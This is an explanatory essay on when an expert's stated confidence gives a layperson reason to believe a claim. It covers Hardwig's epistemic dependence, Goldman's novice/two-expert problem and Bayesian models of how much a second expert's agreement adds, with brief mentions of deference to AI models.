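# Trusting experts and AI models: when stated confidence is a reason to believe

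## What experts, testimony and confidence are

In epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, testimony is someone telling you that something is true, treated as a reason to believe it. It includes weather reports and a friend's remark that the bakery is shut, as well as what witnesses say in court. People depend on testimony for nearly everything they believe about history, medicine or places they have never visited. Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony* that most philosophers agree it is an important source of knowledge but disagree about how and when people learn from it.

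In the hard cases, the speaker knows a great deal, while the listener knows almost nothing and cannot check the claim. Suppose a doctor studies a scan of a lump and tells the patient, "I am 90% sure this is benign." The patient cannot read the scan. Does the doctor's confidence give the patient a good reason to believe that the lump is benign? Here is an argument that it does. Call the doctor A and the claim that the lump is benign p.

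1. A is an expert on p.
2. A is confident that p.
3. When such an expert is confident, the expert usually has good reasons.
4. Good reason to think that A has good reasons for p is good reason to believe p.

So the listener has good reason to believe p.

People often reason in roughly this way, usually without noticing, and each step can fail. The doctor may not be an expert on lumps of this kind. "Confident" has several meanings. Whether confident experts usually have good reasons is a question of fact, and the answer varies with the expert and the field. It depends largely on calibration, the match between how sure someone claims to be and how often they are right. The last premise comes from *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), where John Hardwig defended it as the only way to avoid calling most of our beliefs irrational.

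For the conclusion about the patient to follow, the patient must also have good reason to accept the earlier premises about the doctor. The doctor might be a superb radiologist with excellent reasons, but if the patient has no grounds for thinking so, premise 4 gives the patient no reason to believe the doctor.

### Confidence: manner, number and credence

A listener may call the doctor confident because of an assured manner, such as a steady voice, quick answers and no hedging, or because of the stated probability of 90%. The doctor's credence underlies both. A credence is a degree of belief written as a probability between 0 and 1. A doctor whose credence is 0.9 is as sure that the lump is benign as that a ball drawn blindly from nine white ones and one black one will be white.

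Stated confidence is the degree of certainty that a source expresses in words or as a number. It can differ from the source's credence and from how confident the source sounds. A doctor with a credence of 0.7 may say 90% to keep the patient from worrying. Another may have a credence of 0.9 and mumble the figure. A third may announce firmly that nobody could tell from this scan.

The argument's premise linking confidence to good reasons is most plausible for credence, because the doctor's own degree of belief responds to the shadows on the scan. The patient has access only to what the doctor says and how, so the patient must also infer the doctor's credence from the confidence the doctor expresses.

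A speaker's manner is the worst guide to expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound polished without knowing the subject. In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) allows that quick, smooth replies in a debate may suggest that a speaker has already mastered the material. He also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanor is least trustworthy where people pay well for it, as they did in the sophists' day and still do in adversarial courts.

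When the doctor says the lump is 90% likely to be benign, the doctor is stating a probability, not asserting that the lump is benign. That statement supports, if anything, a credence of about 0.9. Whether that is high enough for the patient to simply believe the lump is benign is a separate question, and a patient deciding whether to have a biopsy will care a good deal about the 10% chance that it isn't.

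### Justification, evidence and defeaters

A belief is justified when the believer has good enough grounds for it, and a justified belief can still be false. If doctors who say they are 90% sure are right nine times in ten, one in ten patients who believe them will be wrong, through no fault in their reasoning.

Philosophers disagree about what makes grounds good. Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, hold that whether a belief is justified depends on the quality of the believer's evidence. Reliabilists hold that it depends on whether the process that produced the belief tends to produce true ones. Nick Leonard illustrates the difference with a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2021). Rebecca, who is reliable, tells you that traffic is bad on one motorway, and Umar, who is unreliable, tells you that another is clear. For all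 you know, they are equally trustworthy. On some reliabilist views you are justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar, which critics find hard to accept, since nothing available to you favours either of them. Goldman is a reliabilist about justification in general, but in *Experts* he stays neutral between the theories and concentrates on the evidence available to the hearer. A hearer choosing between rival speakers, like the patient, cannot use a justification that exists only in a speaker's head.

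Hardwig uses "evidence for p" to mean, roughly, anything that counts toward establishing that p is true, including sound arguments. The scan is evidence in this sense. Hardwig denies that the patient's reason for trusting the doctor is also evidence for p, but *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* argues that it is.

A defeater is information that removes or weakens a justification one would otherwise have. If the patient learns that the clinic mixed up two scans, the doctor's 90% confidence that the lump is benign is no longer a good reason to believe it, even though nothing has shown that the lump is malignant. If the patient then learns that the doctor spotted the mix-up and read the right scan, the justification returns. Leonard, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, distinguishes psychological defeaters, doubts the hearer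 has, from normative defeaters, doubts the hearer ought to have given the evidence. A patient who ignores three letters about the clinic's error rate may feel no doubt and still lack justification.

### Whether a bare assertion is a reason to believe

You ask a stranger where she grew up, and she says Spokane. You have no evidence about whether she is trustworthy. Graham (2016) uses this exchange in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* to set out the main division in the theory of testimony. One side, going back to the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, thinks you may simply believe her. The other, going back to David Hume, thinks you should suspend judgment until you have some reason to think she is sincere and competent.

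In 1993, Tyler Burge stated the permissive view as the Acceptance Principle. It says that a person is entitled to accept anything they understand that someone presents as true, "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so". Burge holds that this entitlement does not depend on experience, so the hearer need not have noticed that people mostly tell the truth. Graham accepts the principle but disputes its basis, arguing that the reliability of ordinary speakers may be a contingent fact about human social life rather than a consequence of the nature of reason.

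Richard Foley reached a similar position in 1994 by distinguishing two kinds of authority. Someone's opinion has derivative authority for me when I have reasons to think that their abilities, information or circumstances put them in a good position to be right. It has fundamental authority when I can reasonably be influenced by it without such reasons. Foley thinks other people's opinions have fundamental authority. Goldman wonders how fundamental this authority can be, since Foley bases it partly on my trust in myself and my similarity to others, and gives self-trust priority when it conflicts with trust in others.

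On the stricter view, the hearer must have positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and those reasons must not rest on more testimony. This rules out gullibility, such as believing an anonymous blogger just because one has no reason to doubt the post. But reasons that don't rest on testimony are hard to find. If I check Alice's word against Bill's and Bill's against Carly's, I either go round in a circle or never stop. A version that requires only reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion avoids the regress, but three-year-olds have no such reasons to trust their parents, and a traveller asking a passer-by for directions to the hotel has hardly any. Goldman is less pessimistic about children. They hear adults talk about the cat while both are looking at it, and that may be decent inductive evidence that people usually talk about what they are in a position to know.

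This dispute is unsettled, and some philosophers now defend hybrid views. Jennifer Lackey requires the hearer to have fairly modest reasons and the speaker to be reliable. We don't need to settle the dispute to consider the case of the doctor, because facts about the speaker matter on every one of these views. Goldman gives two examples. In the first, someone passing you in the street asserts a sophisticated mathematical proposition, which you understand but have never considered. It plainly matters whether the speaker is a mathematics professor you know or a nine-year-old. In the second, you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and color of each passing car. You have some justification for believing the descriptions, but you lose it when you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

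Burge and Foley can explain both cases by saying that the hearer is already entitled to believe the speaker, and that the professor's standing strengthens this entitlement while the child's age or the blindfold defeats it. Someone on Hume's side will say that any justification the hearer has comes from these same facts. On the permissive view, the patient would have some reason to believe the doctor even without the premise that the doctor is an expert. That premise explains why the doctor's word carries so much more weight than a neighbor's.

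Default trust also can't settle whom to believe when experts disagree. If one doctor calls a lump benign and another calls it malignant, the patient has a default entitlement to believe each of them but cannot believe both. *The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy And Appeals To Expert Testimony* (2006) raises the related objection that Burge's account gives no way to distinguish a legitimate appeal to authority from a fallacious one.

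### Experts and novices

Goldman is concerned with experts in knowing things, rather than experts at playing the violin or billiards. He defines an expert in a field as someone who has more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. An expert must also know a substantial number of truths about the field, because avoiding a few falsehoods that nearly everyone else believes doesn't make someone an expert. Goldman admits that this threshold is vague. Finally, an expert must have the skill to use this knowledge to answer new questions correctly, such as a question about a particular patient's lump, which no textbook mentions.

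Goldman separates a field's primary questions, such as whether a drug works, from secondary questions about the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. An expert in the strong sense has extensive knowledge of both. Someone who knows the whole literature can be an expert in a weak sense even if they have drawn largely wrong conclusions from it. A person can also have a reputation for expertise without being an expert in either sense.

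Goldman calls someone a novice in a field if they have no opinions of their own about it, or do not trust those opinions enough to use them in judging people who claim to be experts. A novice is like a juror who did not see the crime and has to decide which eyewitness to believe. The juror can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight.

Hardwig defines an expert as someone whose inquiry into a matter has been sustained, prolonged and systematic. He doesn't require experts to be right, because it would then often be impossible to say who the experts are, even for the experts themselves, whereas outsiders can usually find out who has done the work. He still thinks that where sustained inquiry is both necessary and effective for answering a question, people who have carried it out are less likely to be mistaken than people who have not.

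The word "effective" matters here. Grundmann, in a chapter also titled *Experts*, uses the phrenologist Franz Gall to show why expertise needs an absolute standard. The shape of a skull does not reveal character, so Gall was never an expert on character, whatever his contemporaries thought and however systematically he measured skulls.

Grundmann also objects to defining experts by their true beliefs. Someone who suspends judgment on almost everything has very few false beliefs but is not an expert. Another counterexample is Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a close friend, a world-famous mathematician, who answers any question at once. Max can form any number of true mathematical beliefs, on new questions as well as old. Goldman also requires experts to have skill, but this does not obviously exclude Max, because Goldman lets experts consult outside data banks. Grundmann instead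 defines an expert as someone who has more evidence than most people, reasons better from it, and is sufficiently competent as a result.

The choice of definition affects how much the rest of the argument has to prove. If experts are people who believe many truths and are good at finding more, then calling the doctor an expert already suggests that the doctor is probably right, but the doctor may have no reasons to offer. Grundmann's example is the Indian mathematician Ramanujan, who grasped the correct solutions to many complex problems without having proofs of them. If experts are people who have conducted a long inquiry, the doctor almost certainly has reasons, but they may not be good ones.

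### Epistemic authorities

An epistemic authority is a source much better placed than a particular person to reach the truth on some subject, whereas an expert is an expert for everybody. *Epistemic Authority* (Christoph Jäger, 2022) gives the fullest definition, which *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) adopts. A is a recognized epistemic authority for a person S, in a field at a given time and relative to a goal such as gaining true beliefs, if S correctly believes that A is able and prepared to help S reach that goal. A's ability must also come from actually being in a "substantially advanced epistemic position" compared with S. Lange's example is a patient who defers to a doctor about a diagnosis because the patient recognizes the doctor's medical expertise.

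An authority has to be much more likely to be right than the person relying on them. Jäger notes that we would not normally call one person an authority for another if their rates of being right were 80% and 78%. Authority can also lapse. A doctor whose advice has always been sound stops being your authority on medicine if they one day tell you to take 4,000 pills a day.

Experts and authorities are overlapping but different groups. The radiologist who is an authority for the patient is not one for an equally good radiologist. A brilliant researcher who cannot or will not explain anything to outsiders is an expert but not an authority, because Jäger requires an authority to be able and prepared to help. Conversely, a grandmother can be an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe without being an expert on fish, an example Jäger borrows from Michel Croce. The child's reason for believing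 her fits the four-premise argument about as well as the patient's does, once "authority" replaces "expert" in the first premise. But it is a reason for the child, and a marine biologist who overheard the conversation would learn nothing about fish from the grandmother's confidence.

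## Hardwig's argument that another person's good reasons can be yours

Hardwig opens *Epistemic Dependence* by listing things he believes without having the evidence for them. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car keeps stalling because the carburetor needs rebuilding, and that his irregular heartbeat is a premature ventricular contraction. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but life is too short to collect it for all of them. He asks whether such beliefs are therefore irrational.

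To show that they needn't be, he imagines an expert, A, who has evidence for p, and a layperson, B, who has none but has good reasons to think that A has good reasons for believing p. Hardwig holds that B then has good reasons to believe p as well. This is premise 4 of the argument about the doctor, with the doctor as A and the patient as B. The patient's reasons concern the doctor rather than the lump. They are reasons to think that the doctor has done the inquiry needed to tell whether the lump is benign.

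B may be able to do little more than take A's word. B has not carried out the inquiry, and may lack the competence to do so, or even the talent to acquire that competence. Hardwig, who struggled with freshman calculus, suspects that no amount of effort would give him the evidence for relativity theory. B may also be unable to judge how good A's evidence is. Hardwig can follow a study of how mass media affect voters, but doesn't know enough about methods in social science to assess it. B may not even understand the evidence, or see how it supports p. Hardwig quotes Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch, who say that a layman given the use of an observatory would probably break the instruments, and that if he got a result that contradicted astronomy, he could rightly assume he had made a mistake.

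Hardwig thinks B's belief can be rational despite these limitations. If it could not, a very large share of the beliefs people hold in any complex culture would be unavoidably irrational. The more a culture discovered, the less rational its members would become, because each could master only a smaller part of the knowledge relevant to their beliefs. Hardwig finds this paradoxical.

This argument shows that some secondhand reasons must be good enough, but not which ones. Hardwig distinguishes between believing that A has good reasons, having some reason to believe it, and having good reasons to believe it. A patient who trusts a doctor because the waiting room looks expensive has, at most, some reason. The argument about the doctor requires good reasons, and the patient doesn't gain them just because widespread irrationality would otherwise follow.

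### When a layperson may refuse to defer

Immanuel Kant made "think for oneself" one of his basic rules for avoiding error. Hardwig calls this a romantic ideal. People can become independent of experts on a few subjects they choose, but anyone who tried to do so on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A patient may raise an objection with the doctor, but only someone with the doctor's training can tell whether it is good. The patient may have to accept that it isn't, even though it still seems good to them.

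However, Hardwig thinks a layperson can rationally refuse to defer on the grounds that the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, won't admit a mistake, is covering for colleagues or is giving in to pressure from the profession. He points out that such attacks on the speaker, which textbooks often treat as fallacies, matter more to laypeople than to other experts. A second radiologist who suspects the first of bias can check the scan, but the suspicion may be decisive for a patient, who can't.

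When experts disagree and the layperson can't rank them, Hardwig thinks the layperson can only suspend belief or, where that is impossible or undesirable, form a belief on an admittedly nonrational basis. In other cases, the layperson can't find out who the experts are, and so has nobody to defer to.

Identifying the real experts is a more serious problem than Hardwig makes it sound. He concedes that a person who doesn't know what counts as a good reason in a field can't determine who is really an expert in it. Shrewd questions will expose only the more obvious quacks. He suggests asking other experts, as when a patient asks several physicians about the local cardiologists, but admits that this extends the patient's dependence on experts rather than ending it. Goldman replies that novices need not trust experts blindly, because they can find some evidence of their own about who deserves trust.

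### Ninety-nine authors and 47 events

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is an experiment at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center on charmed particles, short-lived particles that contain a charm quark. The physicists fired a beam of high-energy light into a chamber of liquid hydrogen and photographed the tracks that particles left. Their report in *Physical Review Letters* had 99 authors.

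One of them, William Bugg of the University of Tennessee, told Hardwig how the work was done. The experiment was one of a series that cost perhaps $10 million. Building the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years. Around 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places examined about 2.5 million pictures, measured 300,000 interesting events and used computers to isolate 47 in which charmed particles had appeared. One group, with 40 physicists and technicians, spent about 60 person-years analyzing roughly a third of the data.

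No one could have done all this alone, and many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the article. Bugg expected another group to have a considerably better technique within three years, so a lone physicist's results would have been obsolete long before they were finished. No one was competent in every part of the work, either. The authors were all experimentalists, who could not have revised theory as their results might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have designed and built the equipment.

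Hardwig admits that the example is extreme, though less so within particle physics. The same journal published 42 articles on elementary particles and fields in three months of 1983, and only five had a single author. Even people who work alone rely on others, because most footnotes citing earlier results are appeals to authority.

### Who knows what the team found?

Hardwig reduces this kind of cooperation to a chain of five people:

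- A knows that m.
- B knows that n.
- C knows that A knows that m, and that if m is true, so is o.
- D knows that B knows that n, that C knows that o, and that if n and o are both true, so is p.
- E knows that D knows that p.

In a simplified version of the physics case, A might be an engineer who knows that the cameras were accurate (m). C, who couldn't test a camera, relies on A and concludes that the particle tracks are as long as they look (o). B knows how much light entered the chamber (n). D uses B's figure and C's track lengths to calculate how often the light produces charmed particles (p), and E reads the result in a journal. Suppose that this is the only way to find out p, and that nobody has firsthand evidence for m, n and o together. Does D know that p, and does E?

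Hardwig thinks that if nobody knows p, then most cooperative science cannot produce knowledge. That leaves two possibilities. People may be able to know things vicariously, without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what they know. Someone who has checked a physicist's superb credentials would then know that a quark is a fundamental particle without having any idea what a quark is. Alternatively, the community made up of A, B, C, D and E may know p, though none of its members does. E could then say "we know that p" but not "I know that p". This preserves the old idea that a knower must have the evidence, but requires that knowers are not always individuals.

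In 1985 Hardwig left the choice to the reader, but said the second option might be easier to accept. When he returned to the problem six years later, he cautiously favored vicarious knowledge. Leefmann and Lesle (2018), in *Knowledge from Scientific Expert Testimony without Epistemic Trust*, call the problem Hardwig's trilemma, because a third option is to accept that laypeople lack much of the knowledge we credit them with.

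The patient can leave this choice open, because the conclusion of the argument about the doctor is only that the patient has good reason to believe p. Hardwig suggests that knowing something may require better reasons than rationally believing it.

### Whether the listener has evidence

The most disputed claim in *Epistemic Dependence* is that B's good reasons for believing p are not evidence for p. Hardwig argues first that the case for p is no stronger after B learns of A's evidence than it was before, and second that appeals to authority can't establish truth claims. Each person in a chain may rely on the next, but the chain must end with someone who has the evidence.

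In a footnote, Hardwig considers a case where experts conflict. A has evidence that p, C has evidence that not-p, and B believes p only because of A. Evidence for p ought to count against evidence for not-p. But according to Hardwig, B's reasons don't count against C's, and only A's do. He also thinks B could have good reason to believe that A has good reasons even if there is no evidence for p.

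Ben Almassi named this the no-evidence thesis and rejected it in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, calling Hardwig's arguments for it inconclusive at best. He proposes that if B has good reason to believe that A has good reason to believe p, then B's evidence for p includes that reason.

We can answer most of Hardwig's points by specifying that the evidence is evidence for B. When a detective learns that the laboratory has matched a fingerprint, the detective gains evidence, although the police as a whole do not. The same distinction explains the case of the conflicting experts. B's confidence in A adds little for C, who can examine A's evidence directly, but it may be all that B has. If A turns out to have no evidence, B has been misled, but evidence can mislead. A planted fingerprint is evidence against an innocent suspect until someone discovers that it was planted. Hardwig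 is right that a chain of testimony must start from something other than testimony, but it doesn't follow that people further along the chain have no evidence.

Moretti (2015), in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, turns the objection into a proof about probabilities. He counts something as evidence for a claim if learning it should raise one's credence in the claim. An expert's assertion that p raises the probability that the expert has good evidence for p, and the existence of such evidence raises the probability of p. These two facts alone don't show that the assertion raises the probability of p, because support doesn't always carry over in this way. For example, learning that a die shows one makes it more likely that the number is below four, and learning that the number is below four makes two or three more likely, but learning that the die shows one rules out two and three.

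A theorem by Tomoji Shogenji, which William Roche later generalized, shows that support does carry over if the assertion doesn't make p any less likely once the listener knows whether the expert has good evidence. Moretti argues that ordinary cases of expert testimony in science and mathematics meet this condition.

For example, suppose that before the doctor speaks, the patient thinks there is a 30% chance that the doctor has good evidence that the lump is benign. The patient thinks the lump is 95% likely to be benign if the doctor has such evidence and 50% likely if not. The patient's credence that it is benign should then be 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.64. If the doctor says that the lump is benign and the patient becomes 90% sure that the doctor has good evidence, that credence should rise to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.91, even though the patient has learned about the scan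 only through the doctor.

The condition can fail. Moretti imagines an expert who would publicly assert p only if colleagues had just challenged it with some weak contrary evidence. The assertion would count slightly against p for a listener who knew this and already knew that the expert had good evidence. An example would be a doctor who says "I'm sure it's benign" only when a second scan has raised a doubt. Moretti also sets aside cases where a statement affects its own truth, as when a leading economist predicts a fall in the stock market and investors sell.

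### The charge of incoherence

If testimony never provides evidence, Hardwig's own account of science faces a problem, which Almassi raises by drawing on criticisms by Stella Gaon and Stephen Norris, and which Moretti restates. On Hardwig's account, a layperson's belief that p is rational because the layperson has good reason to think that an expert has evidence for p. But experts get many of their beliefs from other experts, and if testimony provides no evidence, an expert who believes p in this way often has no evidence for it.

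The doctor's case is typical. A radiologist learns from other people's studies which shadows are usually harmless, and has carried out few or none of those studies. Hardwig could restrict his account to experts who report their own research, but laypeople usually can't tell when an expert is doing that. Students in an introductory physics course can tell that the lecturer isn't reporting his or her own research, and it is still rational for them to believe what they are taught.

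Hardwig could restore consistency and keep his main idea. He already allows longer chains, in which B relies on C's assessment of A, so he could say that a layperson needs only good reason to think that the chain ends with somebody who has firsthand evidence. But he could then no longer say in general that the expert the layperson listens to has done the inquiry. Dropping the no-evidence thesis is simpler. It also makes the puzzle about the five knowers less severe, because E would have evidence for p, though of a different kind from A's and B's.

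Moretti considers another defense of Hardwig's thesis. Perhaps "evidence" means evidence for the community as a whole, and testimony merely passes the force of that evidence between its members. The thesis may well be true on that reading, but Moretti calls this a Pyrrhic victory because the thesis would be much less interesting. It would not contradict a court that called an expert's testimony strong evidence.

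Both sides think the patient can have good reason to believe the lump is benign, whether or not the doctor's word counts as evidence. Hardwig notes that most of his other conclusions require only that B's reasons depend on A's. The patient gains no understanding of the scan either way. But if the doctor's word is evidence, it is clearer how strong a reason it provides. The patient can ask how much it should raise the probability that the lump is benign, and how it compares with a conflicting opinion. Hardwig's account has no obvious way to answer those questions, so Almassi's view is more useful here as well as more plausible.

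### Trust in the expert's character

According to *Contextual Trust* (2023), Hardwig wrote "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991) to challenge the idea that knowledge rests on evidence rather than trust. Scientists who work together can't check most of what their colleagues tell them, so they have to trust one another, and Hardwig calls this trust blind.

The listener must rely partly on the expert's character. The expert has to be honest, or they may say things they don't believe. They also have to be competent and to have considered this particular question carefully, since even a good radiologist can read a scan too quickly. Hardwig adds that experts must be able to judge how much they know and how reliable that knowledge is, without exaggerating either. An honest, skilled and careful doctor who lacks this ability may say they are 90% sure of a diagnosis when the evidence supports only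 70%.

Trust might rest on incentives instead of character. Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, describe a model by Michel Blais, who in 1987 treated scientific testimony as a repeated game. Researchers reward colleagues who have told them the truth and punish those who haven't, so honesty is in their interest. Hardwig objects that institutions often have no effective sanctions for fraud. Karen Frost-Arnold adds that some researchers ask each other for information only once, and that graduate students can't retaliate against anyone. A patient who sees a specialist once similarly has little opportunity to reward or punish the specialist.

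Other philosophers think Hardwig exaggerates how blind this trust is, because hearers usually have indirect evidence, such as several people's reports of the same thing or an expert's record of successful predictions. In reply, Boaz Miller compares two cases that look the same to a scientist. A colleague announces a discovery in both, but the colleague's evidence is adequate in the first and defective in the second. The scientist gains knowledge only in the first case, so Miller concludes that the colleague must hold part of the evidence that justifies the scientist's belief.

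This is a reasonable argument about knowledge, though one could also say that knowledge depends on facts about the speaker that aren't part of the hearer's justification. The argument is less convincing about justified belief, because the scientist has equally good grounds in both cases, as in the example of Rebecca's and Umar's traffic reports.

### De Branges's proof

The history of the Bieberbach conjecture suggests that mathematics is no exception to this, even though a proof is on the page for anyone to check. The conjecture concerns functions that map a disk into the plane without sending two points to the same place. Such a function can be written as an infinite sum of powers of z, starting with z itself. In 1916 Ludwig Bieberbach conjectured that the number multiplying the nth power is never larger than n in size, and he proved this for the second power. Proofs for the third and fourth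 powers followed in 1923 and 1955. In 1984 Louis de Branges of Purdue University proved the conjecture for all powers.

De Branges's colleagues did not believe him at first. According to ThatsMaths' *De Branges's Proof of the Bieberbach Conjecture* (2021), he had previously announced other advances that turned out to be invalid. He had proved a stronger conjecture by I. M. Milin, who was in Leningrad, and he was due to visit the Soviet Union that spring on an academic exchange. Purdue University's *Purdue Professor Solves 68-Year-Old Math Problem* calls this a remarkable coincidence. De Branges presented the proof to Milin and his students in a series of seminars. The Leningrad mathematicians went through the argument, filled in a few gaps and accepted it. Milin and two colleagues then circulated a distilled version, as FitzGerald and Pommerenke (1985) record.

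De Branges had excellent reasons to believe his claim before he went to Leningrad. Most other mathematicians did not yet have good reasons to believe it, so on Hardwig's principle they were right not to accept it yet. The seminars changed the proof only by filling gaps, but afterwards a mathematician who had never read it could rely on people who had. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2021) gives a reason to want several such readers. Experts check proofs in different ways, depending on their background knowledge and preferences, so each may catch errors that another would miss.

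De Branges's earlier announcements also show why an expert's confidence is not enough for Hardwig's argument. He was an accomplished mathematician, but he had announced proofs both when he had one and when he didn't, so another announcement was a poor guide to whether he had one this time. Hardwig's principle applies when the listener has good reasons to think the expert has good reasons. The patient can't see the doctor's reasons and has only a stated 90% to go on. That number helps if doctors say it more often when they have good reasons than when they don't, and Hardwig doesn't argue that they do.

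## Goldman's five ways for a novice to judge experts

A patient shows the same scan to two doctors. One says the lump is benign, the other says it is malignant, and the patient can't read the scan. Goldman calls this the novice/two-expert problem. He asks whether people can be justified in trusting one supposed expert more than another while remaining novices themselves. A radiologist could compare each doctor's past judgments with her own, but the patient has none to compare them with.

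Goldman thinks Hardwig gave up on this problem too soon. Call the doctor's reasons for thinking the lump benign R. The patient lacks R but may have other reasons, R*, for thinking that the doctor has good reasons, or better ones than the rival doctor. Hardwig's own principle requires R*. He said little about where laypeople could find it, though, and in 1991 he described their trust as blind, which Goldman takes to imply that it can't be rationally justified. Goldman claims only that novices can sometimes get R*. He suggests five places to look:

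- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- other experts' assessments of how expert they are, including credentials
- evidence of their interests and biases
- their track records

Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, separates four questions that a novice might use such evidence to answer: whether someone is an expert at all, whether they are more expert than a rival, whether they are sincere, and whether a particular statement they make is likely to be true. A good answer to one question may not settle the others, because an excellent radiologist can lie and an honest one can be biased without knowing it.

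### Arguments the novice can't follow

Some statements in an expert's argument are exoteric, meaning that the novice can find out whether they are true. If the doctor says the lump already appeared on a scan two years ago, the patient can ask for the old report. Other statements are esoteric, meaning that the novice can't check them, such as the claim that lumps with this kind of edge are rarely malignant. The patient may understand that claim, but may not even understand others that use technical terms.

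Goldman says a hearer gets direct justification from an argument by becoming justified in believing its premises and in thinking that they support the conclusion. This seldom happens when experts disagree, because the important premises are usually esoteric and the other expert disputes them.

Indirect justification comes from the way the experts argue. Suppose the first doctor has a rebuttal whenever the second offers evidence that the lump is malignant, but the second never answers the first doctor's evidence. The patient can't tell whether the rebuttals are correct, but the best explanation of the pattern may be that the first doctor knows more, which would make that doctor more likely to be right.

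Goldman distinguishes this kind of superiority from debating skill, but a novice may be unable to. Guerrero points out that a good coach would train an expert to answer every objection confidently, even when the expert had no real answer. Since the novice isn't judging the content, coaching can achieve almost anything. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. The patient probably learns more from hearing two colleagues disagree in a corridor than a juror does from two witnesses who have rehearsed with lawyers.

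### When a second expert adds weight

If another doctor agrees that the lump is benign, it seems obvious that the patient should be more confident. A model by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner gives some weight to everyone whose opinion is better than a random guess, so each additional believer moves the listener further toward their view.

Goldman's counterexample is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru, because they hold the same beliefs, but a thousand of them give an outsider no more reason to believe something than the guru alone does. Similarly, a rumor becomes no more credible when four people repeat it if they all heard it from the same source.

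He supports this with a short derivation. Let X and Y be experts who both believe p. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how probable it is if p is true, divided by how probable it is if p is false. By Bayes's theorem, a listener who learns the evidence should multiply the odds on p by this ratio. For X's belief alone, the ratio is

P(X believes p, given that p is true) / P(X believes p, given that p is false).

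The probability that both experts believe p is the probability that X does, multiplied by the probability that Y does given that X does. So the ratio for both experts together is the ratio for X alone multiplied by

P(Y believes p, given that X does and p is true) / P(Y believes p, given that X does and p is false).

If these two probabilities are equal, they cancel out and Y's agreement adds nothing. It supports p further only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. A slavish follower fails this test, and so does someone who agrees with X 40% of the time, whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls both non-discriminating reflectors of X.

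For example, suppose the patient starts with even odds that the lump is benign. X would call it benign with probability 0.8 if it is and 0.2 if it isn't. X's opinion then has a likelihood ratio of 4, so the odds become 4 to 1 and the patient's credence becomes 0.80. What Y adds depends on how Y came to agree:

| Second expert | Chance of agreeing if X is right | Chance of agreeing if X is wrong | Odds that the lump is benign | Patient's credence |
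|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| Independent and as good as X | 0.8 | 0.2 | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |
| Follower | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| Partly independent | 0.9 | 0.6 | 6 to 1 | 0.86 |

"Independent" here means independent given the truth about p. Two good doctors who read the scan in separate rooms will usually agree, because they are looking at the same lump. They are independent in this sense if, given whether the lump is benign, one doctor's opinion makes no difference to how likely the other is to share it.

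So a novice should sometimes side with the minority. If two independent doctors as good as X call the lump benign, while one equally good doctor and nine followers call it malignant, the odds are 16 × 1/4, or 4 to 1, that it is benign, and the patient should believe the two. Goldman makes the same point about creationists. He thinks they depend more on their opinion leaders than evolutionary scientists do on theirs, so he would not advise a novice to believe creationists even if they were more numerous.

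To use this result, the novice needs some idea of how Y reached a conclusion. Y may have examined the evidence separately, as when two laboratories run their own experiments. Or Y may have listened to X's reasons, looked for flaws and found none. Goldman thinks novices can often expect scientists to criticize one another in this way, which makes their agreement at least partly independent. John Pollock suggested to him that novices may assume full independence unless they have evidence against it. Goldman disagrees, because people in the same field have often learned from the same person. Two doctors who trained under one professor may share that professor's mistakes, and two AI models trained on much the same text may share the errors in that text.

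However, independence is not valuable in itself. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, criticizes Finnur Dellsén's attempt to prove that agreement among experts is a better sign of truth when they decide more autonomously. The proof assumes that a more autonomous group and a more dependent group are equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is true. Since the more dependent group agrees more often overall, all its extra agreement must then occur when the hypothesis is false. Assuming instead that the groups are equally likely to agree on false hypotheses would reverse the result.

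Dependence can even help. Suppose Y checks X's reasoning and endorses it 95% of the time when X is right but only 10% of the time when X is wrong. Y's endorsement then raises the odds that the lump is benign to 38 to 1 and the patient's credence to 0.97, compared with 0.94 after an independent second opinion. The Leningrad mathematicians who accepted de Branges's proof depended on him for the whole argument, but their agreement carried weight because they had checked it for gaps. Wright thinks autonomy and varied skills help groups of experts in a similar way, by letting members raise more kinds of objection before they accept a hypothesis.

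### Followers who know whom to follow

Coady (2007) argues in *When experts disagree* that agreement among experts can count as evidence even when their opinions are not independent. He claims that Goldman's formal argument to the contrary relies on an illegitimate assumption, and he gives a qualified defense of siding with the larger number of experts.

His reply relies on meta-expertise, the ability to tell who has expertise in a field. Alexandra (2014), reviewing a later book by Coady, explains it using climate change as an example. Suppose most climate scientists believe that humans are warming the planet only because a few colleagues have told them so, while a small number of dissenters have each studied the evidence on their own. The majority's opinion still matters, because climate scientists are good at judging which of their colleagues to believe. Alexandra finds this argument persuasive.

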